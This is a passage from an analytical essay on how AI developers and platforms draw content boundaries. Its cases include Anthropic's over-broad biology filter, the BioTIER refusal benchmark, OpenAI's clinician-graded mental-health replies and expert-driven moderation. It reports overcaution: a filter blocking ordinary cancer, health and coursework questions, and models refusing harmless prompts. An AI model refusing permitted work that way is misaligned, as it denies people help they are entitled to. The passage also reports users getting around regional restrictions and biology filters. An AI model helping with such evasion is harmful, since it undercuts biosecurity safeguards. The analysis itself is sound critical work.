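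Anthropic made the filter broad on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic chose to release the model sooner for programmers and other users, accepting that the filter would make many mistakes in biology.

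Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, measured some of those mistakes. Between 9 and 12 June, they tested Fable 5 on 500 questions from a collection of health queries that ordinary people type into search engines. The filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. The rate was 88.9% for cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and 68.0% for infectious disease, the only one of the three with an obvious connection to biological weapons.

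The filter redirected 63.1% of questions about a patient's outlook and none of those about treatment. It redirected 95% of questions containing the word "survive". No specialist would have redirected these questions, since knowing how many people survive a cancer doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Adiniaev and colleagues concluded that the filter was responding to disease vocabulary and phrasing, not to unsafe intent.

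The 48.6% figure may not hold for health questions in general. The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which probably grouped questions with the same opening words, so the sample may include unusually many like "Can this be cured?" People who used Anthropic's apps still got an answer, from a model that had been among the company's best a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic had said that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Adiniaev and colleagues checked whether that held for health questions. Their figure and Anthropic's can both be right, because the 5%, like Meta's 13%, is an average, and most people were not asking about their health.

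### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

An anonymous biologist listed many objections to the safeguards in a guest blog post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and the author thought a history of interest in biology might be enough to trigger it. The author also objected that Anthropic justified these restrictions with biosecurity tests that outsiders could not inspect.

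As a substitute, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis that Anthropic had released. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another listed the wrong species name for a norovirus as the correct answer. These errors are only weak evidence about the secret tests, which measure something else. The biologist found them in about an hour, relied on another company's AI to check some answers, and acknowledged that some of the criticisms might be wrong.

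The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, although publishing detailed questions about biological weapons would itself be dangerous. The specialists who wrote WMDP had the same problem and kept their most sensitive questions private.

The biologist's deeper objection was that slow laboratory work limits what anyone can do in biology more than a shortage of intelligence does, so a clever chatbot changes less than Anthropic supposes. Some evidence supports this. NTI describes a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' laboratory work. But the trial was too small to rule out a benefit, and another study found that models helped substantially with biology done on a computer. Fable 5 is also about a year newer than the models in the trial, and Anthropic reports that it outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

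Anthropic conceded that the filter caught too much, but it did not concede that the danger was exaggerated. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, pointed out that a model marketed for scientific research handed the question of what a prion is to a weaker model. The site quoted Anthropic as saying it had needed to be "overly conservative". Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic promised to reduce the mistakes.

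In August Anthropic defended its caution at greater length, arguing that dangerous and useful research often look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Experts can exploit this resemblance by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research, and US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. This is a good argument for redirecting advanced virology, but it doesn't justify redirecting a question about surviving cancer. Anthropic presented that redirection as a temporary drawback of releasing the model early.

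### What Anthropic redrew in August

Anthropic introduced a new filter on 6 August. Anthropic describes biology content as a spectrum with four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for good or harm), very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. Both the old and new filters were meant to block the first two. The third is a safety margin, which the filter blocks in case a request is more dangerous than it looks. The new filter has a much smaller margin.

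Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then produced new training data and retrained the filter. The announcement doesn't name the experts, give their fields or describe what they changed. A virologist, a family doctor and a biology teacher would each notice different mistakes, so it matters which kinds of experts Anthropic asked.

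In the company's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. On its help page, which now also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic adds drug design to these areas and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

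The 85% figure shows how broad the original filter was. Suppose it redirected 1,000 requests and the new filter redirects only 150 of them. If the new filter is right about the other 850, at most 15% of the original's redirects were correct.

But the 85% reduction doesn't show whether the new filter is right about them. If 60 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, the new filter might catch all 60 or only 40, and the reduction would be the same. Anthropic says only that it verified the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It gives no miss rate, and doesn't say how many requests it tested or who wrote them. A detailed account of the misses could help an attacker, but an overall rate would reveal much less.

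Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes the 85% as a fall in how often the filter flags harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, whereas the August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. If the filter still caught every dangerous request, flags on harmless ones should have fallen by a larger percentage than total fallbacks. Both figures could be about 85% if nearly all the original fallbacks came from harmless requests, or if the filter also began to miss dangerous ones. Anthropic most likely described one measurement loosely, but a published miss rate would show whether the filter had become worse at catching dangerous requests.

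### Three groups of questions

BioTIER, a test from the Massachusetts biosecurity research group SecureBio, measures both kinds of error. Unlike WMDP, which tests a model's knowledge, it tests which questions a model answers. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report in *BioTIER* that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review, and the team kept only those on which the reviewers agreed.

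| Group | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrowest and most dangerous topics | Nobody, except vetted people testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods that someone could misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

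The last group is difficult for a filter that reacts to vocabulary, because 10 of its 24 themes come from subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons. The prompts in the other two groups vary in tone and directness, and some deliberately name no agent. Official lists are still useful here, because SecureBio tags prompts that involve select agents, and a company could keep those restricted even for verified researchers.

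The team gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. Three language models, including two of the 52, judged by majority vote whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. The table shows selected results and combines the first two groups as prompts a model should refuse from the general public.

| Model | Refused, first test | Refused, 2 July 2026 | Harmless prompts answered, first test |
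|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% | – | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most dangerous prompts, but also about 34 of the 144 harmless ones. Most of those were close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, such as general questions about a risky subject, so refusing them is more understandable than the launch filter's response to cancer questions. Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other companies' models did.

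Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Between May and July, its refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. A filter outside the model produced nearly all the July refusals but none of those in May. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 moved in the opposite direction over the same weeks, so a published score can go out of date quickly.

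SecureBio also found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme in the most dangerous group. It does not name the theme for safety reasons. The theme accounted for more than 40% of the failures of each of the four most cautious models, so developers working separately had apparently left the same gap. SecureBio could find the gap because specialists had decided beforehand which subjects belonged in the category. Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed it, because they mostly agreed.

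The models may also rank dangers differently from the specialists. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam refused 62.9% of the most dangerous prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones. If Beam shares the blind spot, that could explain why it refused the most dangerous prompts less often. The report also cautions that a high refusal rate doesn't show how much refusals hinder people doing legitimate biology.

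BioTIER counts a partial or inaccurate answer the same as a complete and accurate one, and it uses only single questions in English. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgments about where risk begins are partly subjective. AI companies helped pay for the test, though the team says funders did not help write it.

The paper discusses no results for Fable 5. Anthropic could run its old and new filters on all three groups and publish the totals, which would give outsiders some evidence about misses as well as false alarms.

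SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also warns that there are limits to what any single company can achieve. Openly downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and none of the downloadable models tested refused even half of the dangerous prompts. The anonymous biologist similarly argued that Chinese models would make restrictions pointless within a year. But a delay can still be useful if it gives governments and laboratories time to prepare.

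### Five cases of working scientists

BioTIER's specialists can sort questions by subject, but judging the middle group also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which the company had far more information than a single question provides and still could not establish intent. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and they used models other than Fable 5. Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

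In one case, the filter blocked a grant application to study changes that could help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and resist the immune system. Such research might help vaccine developers, or it might make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic became more suspicious because the scientists appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The written description of the experiments would have been the same if they had been planned at a university.

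Another scientist used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the body's defences. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic notes that the findings would be equally useful to someone trying to strengthen one.

Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical goals such as new painkillers. The filter mostly let them continue, as Anthropic intended when it designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons. One told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in progress reports for a national research programme. That could be concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished work. A filter that looked for the names of listed agents would have found nothing in those reports.

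The remaining case involved research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filter blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which gave mainly clerical help. This suggests the filter can limit the help a person gets in the areas it was built for, even when nobody knows their intent.

Asking the scientists about their aims might not have helped either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher can therefore describe a project honestly and still be wrong about its purpose.

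Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation", but the headline claims more than Anthropic did. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) more carefully reported that the company could not determine whether the researchers meant to cause harm.

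Outside specialists can't check Anthropic's reading of these cases, because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries and some scientific details, partly to protect the scientists. Anthropic also chose these cases as notable examples. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The clearest reason for the bans was that the users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, which it could establish without judging the biology.

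### Checking the researcher

Anthropic concluded that a filter alone cannot both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harm, and that companies also need to know who their users are. Feldman and colleagues propose a system based on banks' checks on their customers. A university or company would vouch for its researchers, and the AI provider would screen the results and watch for unusual patterns over time. If someone developing a flu vaccine produced sequences that resembled a virus, a reviewer would probably let the work continue. The same sequences from someone registered to study mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, would lead to a closer investigation.

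Anthropic was already exempting some users from its filters in 2025, after checking their organisations and security practices by hand. In September 2026 it announced a larger scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Approved professionals can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but safeguards suited to professional research. The first participants, all from US organisations, had enrolled by then.

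OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. The company considers each institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls before approving access. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. In April 2026, OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, through trusted access. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

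These schemes broadly follow BioTIER's recommendation for its middle group, but Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, impostors may get in, and institutions differ in how well they supervise research. Checking someone's identity also doesn't reveal their intentions. In the chikungunya case, the institution was part of what worried Anthropic, so its endorsement of a user would have given little reassurance.

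Feldman and colleagues would let each provider decide which institutions to trust, and would exclude people and organisations on government sanctions lists. Their proposal would again rely on official lists, now of people and organisations instead of viruses, and these may be as political as the ones Meta relies on. A scientist at a small college or in a country without access could also be shut out for reasons unrelated to the research. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers, which would help some of these researchers.

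Verification doesn't help most of the people the launch filter inconvenienced. A patient with a question about cancer or a student with biology homework is unlikely to belong to an approved institution, and shouldn't need to. Their main protection against mistakes is a constitution that describes ordinary medicine and teaching accurately, with examples that doctors and teachers have checked.

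## Keeping experts in the process: OpenAI's clinicians and other arrangements

Anthropic asked experts to comment on its biology rules but published little about who they were or what they changed. OpenAI has disclosed more about its work on mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped change ChatGPT's replies to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, are at risk of suicide or self-harm, or have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

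### What the clinicians wrote and graded

OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and the replies it does and doesn't want. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions and policies. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies to sample prompts, analysed and rated models' replies, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI counts anyone who did at least one of these things as a contributor. To compare models, psychiatrists and psychologists graded just over 1,800 replies.

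Clinicians therefore had some part at all six points where misspecification enters, from the choice of category to later revision. They seem to have had the least influence on the choice of category, since OpenAI picked the areas, which the clinicians it consulted endorsed.

| Area | Users with possible signs in a given week | Automated score, August to October 2025 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' grades | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
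|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% | about 80% |

OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that its detection of such rare conversations produces false positives, so the true number could be quite different.

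The clinicians' grades showed a smaller improvement than the automated test's scores. For psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell by 39% in the clinicians' grades, while the automated scores imply a fall of 89%. Part of the gap may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The choice of test cases also matters because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score. A language model then graded the replies against OpenAI's policies, so a mistake in a policy could have raised the score.

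### How often the clinicians agreed

Clinicians judged whether each reply was desirable, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These figures include agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians rejected half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rejected a fifth. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair" but doesn't publish the share of replies that clinicians rejected.

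Whether such labels can be combined into one correct answer depends on why the clinicians disagreed. Suppose that every reply has a right answer and that each clinician independently finds it with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71% to 77% would mean that each clinician is right 82% to 87% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% to 95% of the time, so OpenAI could get fairly reliable labels by paying for more opinions. But if clinicians disagree because they have different ideas of good care, a majority vote only shows which idea was more common on the panel.

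Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found little agreement among three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately scored 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

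The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of those scores, 3, reflects neither standard.

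The study has only three raters, and the intraclass correlation also falls when replies are similar in quality, as those from four modern chatbots may well be. But random error can't explain such a consistent gap between two people. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points for each) than about replies to people with ADHD (0.46).

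A company can settle much of the dispute over limits, which Jafari and colleagues call an irreducible conflict of values, by deciding whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI. Raters would then have little left to disagree about. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, showed that setting criteria in advance can work well. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions for judging whether replies to people with psychosis are safe. Two raters applied the questions to 64 replies with a kappa of 0.80, and the best of three language models reached 0.75 against the raters' agreed answers.

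The precise questions still depend on a contested clinical judgment. One is whether the reply challenges the user's delusion, which Reese and colleagues count as a fault because it may make the person look for more evidence. OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts would fail this test, because it includes the sentence "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Two groups that both consulted clinicians therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same sentence, and high agreement within either group would not have revealed the conflict.

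BioTIER kept only the prompts its reviewers agreed on. This makes a test more reliable, but a mental health test built that way would probably lose many of its questions about suicide. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping each expert's label, asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and treating disagreement as a reason for a more cautious system or a human review. For a crisis hotline, whose purpose is known, they suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose. This is harder to do for ChatGPT, because its next user may be in danger or just curious.

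### Criticism and later changes

Outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's figures. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes an earlier warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its internal benchmarks test beyond the category names.

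The claim that ChatGPT improved has some outside support. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that an MIT lab found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The lab had earlier studied heavy users with OpenAI, and OpenAI's safety researchers then suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe harm.

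OpenAI has since added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model, according to its *GPT-5 system card addendum GPT-5.1*. In May 2026 it also addressed a weakness that Jafari's psychiatrists had complained about, that a single reply gives little information about the person who receives it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next. Clinicians helped decide when ChatGPT should create a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the note should count. Engineers alone would have had little basis for answering these questions about the threshold and what evidence a label may use.

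OpenAI says the share of safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by 50%. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the share could have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

### Letting a model clear the easy cases

Experts could never read more than a tiny fraction of what people write to ChatGPT or post on a large platform. A model can help them use their time better by removing the obviously harmless items from the queue. Google tried this with PaLM 2, a now outdated model, on a queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. About 90% of the reports were wrong. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, estimated that the model could clear 41.5% of the queue while passing on 95.1% of the violations.

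The figure comes from a model that ran in the background on 2,700 items over 30 days, while people reviewed all of them as usual. It is easy to misread because the paper's summary describes it as automating decisions in a live queue. If 10% of the items were violations, the model would have cleared about 1,120 items, including 13 violations. Reviewers would have had 1,580 left, of which 16% were violations, so most of their work would still have been on harmless posts.

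Those 13 missed violations are probably the ones that take special knowledge to recognise, so the count understates their importance. In a separate experiment, the model identified "88" as a Nazi reference, which a human rater had apparently missed, but it missed a disguised slur. If the model clears a post like that, no specialist will see it. A platform can have specialists check a random sample of cleared posts, but at this rate a sample of 100 would contain only about one violation.

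Triage mainly improves the labels, because reviewers have more time for difficult items. It also forces the platform to choose a threshold openly. It doesn't help the platform choose or word a category. Google's team made the wording cruder so that the model would miss less. For example, they might replace a rule against demeaning people because of their race with one that covers any mention of a person's race, with reviewers correcting the false alarms.

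That reliance is justified only if the reviewers really check. In another trial, the model highlighted the words it identified as breaking a rule. Reviewers' precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in the time they took. However, the reviewers were volunteers, and the team compared two consecutive fortnights instead of assigning people at random. Thomas and colleagues also warn that such help may bias people towards agreeing with the model. A reviewer who makes a thousand decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each, so accepting the highlighted answer is tempting. A platform could measure this bias by occasionally highlighting the wrong words and counting how many reviewers object. It could also have experts record their own answers first, as they did in OpenAI's 2023 procedure with GPT-4.

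Newer models may make the sorting harder. Google set its threshold using the probability that the model gave to the answer "Yes", but Meta's researchers found that a reasoning model's probabilities are a poor guide to which posts are hard.

### Past decisions as precedents

Experts can also decide a large set of cases once and let software apply those decisions to similar posts. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote, has tested such a system on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. These posts often rely on sarcasm or insinuation, which are hard to capture in a written rule.

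*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns posts a risk level. A model first summarizes each post, keeping the most suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that expert moderators have sorted into four risk levels. Each case has its own similarity threshold, which is stricter when the hostility is only implied. The post gets the most common risk level among the cases that meet their thresholds. If no case is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person.

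The last step is valuable because it identifies posts unlike anything the experts have considered. A model working from a written policy will normally give an answer for those posts too.

The system also performed well when the rules changed. New exceptions altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts, but average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a conventionally trained model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The method still requires expert work, although Lu and colleagues call it "training-free". About 8,000 of the 40,000 cases needed new labels, and in the experiment the moderators had already marked which posts the exceptions covered. A platform that had to find and relabel them at 300 a week, the rate of expert labelling that Meta's researchers described, would need about six months.

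Precedents cover the examples and labels directly and make later revision easier to control, because staff can find and correct the case behind a bad decision. But they also spread mistakes. When Thomas and colleagues showed a model five similar posts and deliberately reversed the label on one, its accuracy was up to 7.2 percentage points lower than with examples chosen by hand.

A bigger limitation is that a stored post often lacks the facts that decided the case. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, spent two to four hours with each of 39 moderators and members of 13 online communities. Moderators commonly looked at a user's profile, past posts and neighbouring discussions before removing anything. One community allowed self-promotion only on "Promo Friday". If the same promotional post appeared there on Friday and again on Saturday, a library that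 recorded only the text would contain two contradictory precedents.

Recording the reasons for each decision would help. Lu's library stores them only for auditors, and they don't affect the vote. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), an earlier version of the idea, a language model identifies which past decisions are relevant to a new comment. This can help it account for more of the differences that matter, but not for details nobody recorded, such as the day of the week. Abonizio and colleagues had moderators talk through particular decisions step by step, which is a good way to discover what a record should include but takes a lot of the moderators' time.

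### Testing whether a rule is clear

Experts' time is also wasted when they argue over a rule that simply needs rewriting. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to find such rules before anyone enforces them. They give a group of raters a rule and a set of cases, and ask whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it. If x is the average verdict in favour of permitting a case, from 0 to 1, then

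disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

The result is 0 if everyone agrees, 1 if opinion is evenly split, and 0.36 if 27 of 30 raters give the same clear answer. A rule's ambiguity is the average result over all cases.

In the automated version, GPT-5 invents difficult cases and describes people with a stake in the issue, and a smaller model answers as each of those people. Related work by Luxi He and colleagues, which Dong and colleagues summarise, has a panel of language models judge whether behaviour complies with a rule, then rewrites the rule to reduce disagreement. Another study cited by Dong and colleagues found that different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time, which is within the range of agreement among OpenAI's clinicians.

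Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones so far. On 20 university speech policies, automated rankings of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with human raters' rankings. With so few policies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.75. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule is worked even less well.

The human version is not very expensive. Each policy had 30 raters, and each rater received $6 for judging 20 cases under two policies, so the experiment paid about 300 people a total of $1,800. Clinicians or lawyers would cost far more, but a company could use lay raters to find the unclear rules and ask specialists only about those.

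This kind of test checks the wording of a category's boundary, and a team can repeat it after each revision. It would have revealed the psychiatrists' dispute about whether a chatbot must say it is an AI, but not the error in Meta's rule on "shaheed", which was clearly worded. The result also depends on the cases. Dong's team drew the cases for its human experiment from real campus controversies, while a model generating cases about an Arabic word might never produce one involving a street name.

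### Experts the company does not choose

All these arrangements let the company decide whom to ask and whether to listen. OpenAI also has an eight-member council on well-being and AI, which includes professors of psychology and of health technology, according to OpenAI's *Expert council on well-being and AI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company briefed the council in January 2026 on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and that the members unanimously objected. They expected the mode to encourage emotional dependence and thought that minors would get around the age check.

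OpenAI kept developing the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point its age-detection system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. The experts on the council opposed the plan even though OpenAI had picked them, but they lacked the power to stop it. Their objection was about what the product should allow at all, which is decided at the same early stage where OpenAI's clinicians had the least influence.

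The EU's Digital Services Act gives some outside experts a formal role that platforms cannot withdraw. Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works accurately and objectively. Police units and charities that run child-abuse hotlines can qualify. Platforms, apart from small ones, must prioritise trusted flaggers' reports and decide on them without undue delay. The regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many poor reports.

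A trusted flagger mostly labels posts one at a time. Its reports may also give a platform examples of a harm that the platform's classifiers miss, such as a new coded phrase. The scheme covers only illegal content, so the flagger has no say over the platform's own rules. The platform still makes the final decision on each report.

Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on how many notices they sent and what the platforms did about them. A high removal rate could mean that the notices were accurate, or that hurried reviewers removed whatever a trusted organisation reported. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the posts to find out which. The Act provides no funding for the work, which gives trade bodies and public agencies an advantage over small charities with expertise in a rare language or a particular conflict. Because it requires independence from platforms but not from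 governments, a state could favour organisations that share its priorities.

The scheme also gives trusted flaggers priority only when they ask a platform to take something down. If the Syrian Archive were a trusted flagger and YouTube removed evidence of an air strike, that status would not help it get the video restored faster.
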